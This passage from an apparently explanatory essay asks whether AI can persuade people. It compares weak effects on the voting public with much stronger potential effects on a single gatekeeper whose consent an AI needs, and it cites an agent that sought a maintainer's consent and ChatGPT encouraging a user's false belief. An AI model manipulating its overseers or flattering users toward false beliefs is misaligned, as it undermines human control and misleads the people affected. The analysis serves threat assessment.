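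Leaks, lawsuits and company records should expose hidden influence, and large effects should still change election results even if nobody knows the cause. Secrecy could therefore hide many small effects, or larger ones that cancel out because both sides use AI, but it could hardly hide an AI that was winning over much of the public for one side. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, because most people will still consume little political news and lasting changes in public opinion will still be hard to achieve.

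### Influence over one chosen person

Attention is the best-supported explanation for the gap, and it hardly applies to a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper has agreed to read what the AI writes, or does so as a job. Suppose that a conversation changes the minds of 5 per cent of the people who have it, and that 1 per cent of the public can be drawn into one:

effect on the public = 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent

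effect on people who are sure to listen = 1 × 0.05 = 5 per cent

The same AI, with no more skill, is a hundred times as effective on people who are sure to listen. Even if the effects of persuasion fade, a gatekeeper needs only a moment to open the door. That leaves only one of the obstacles Simon describes, the difficulty of changing a settled view, which he considers the harder one.

A persuader with only one target can also put far more effort into persuading that person. A campaign that gains a vote for $50 has done well, whereas an AI that needs one particular engineer's consent could justify months of preparation. Election results can't show how well such preparation would work, because no campaign has a reason to try it on an ordinary voter.

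However, the individual cases don't show that an AI could persuade a particular person chosen in advance. Nobody had selected Brooks from among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, and an AI assigned to someone else might have talked for 300 hours without persuading them. Brooks also wanted his discovery to be real, so ChatGPT was encouraging a hope he already had, whereas a gatekeeper who fears what the AI might do starts out wanting to resist it.

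The Reddit users were targeted individually, but they had asked to be challenged. The July 2026 case, in which the AI agent needed a maintainer's consent and didn't get it, is a closer comparison. A useful record of such cases would have to include both failed and successful attempts to persuade named people who were already suspicious. Companies that catch an AI trying to influence their staff are in the best position to start such a record.
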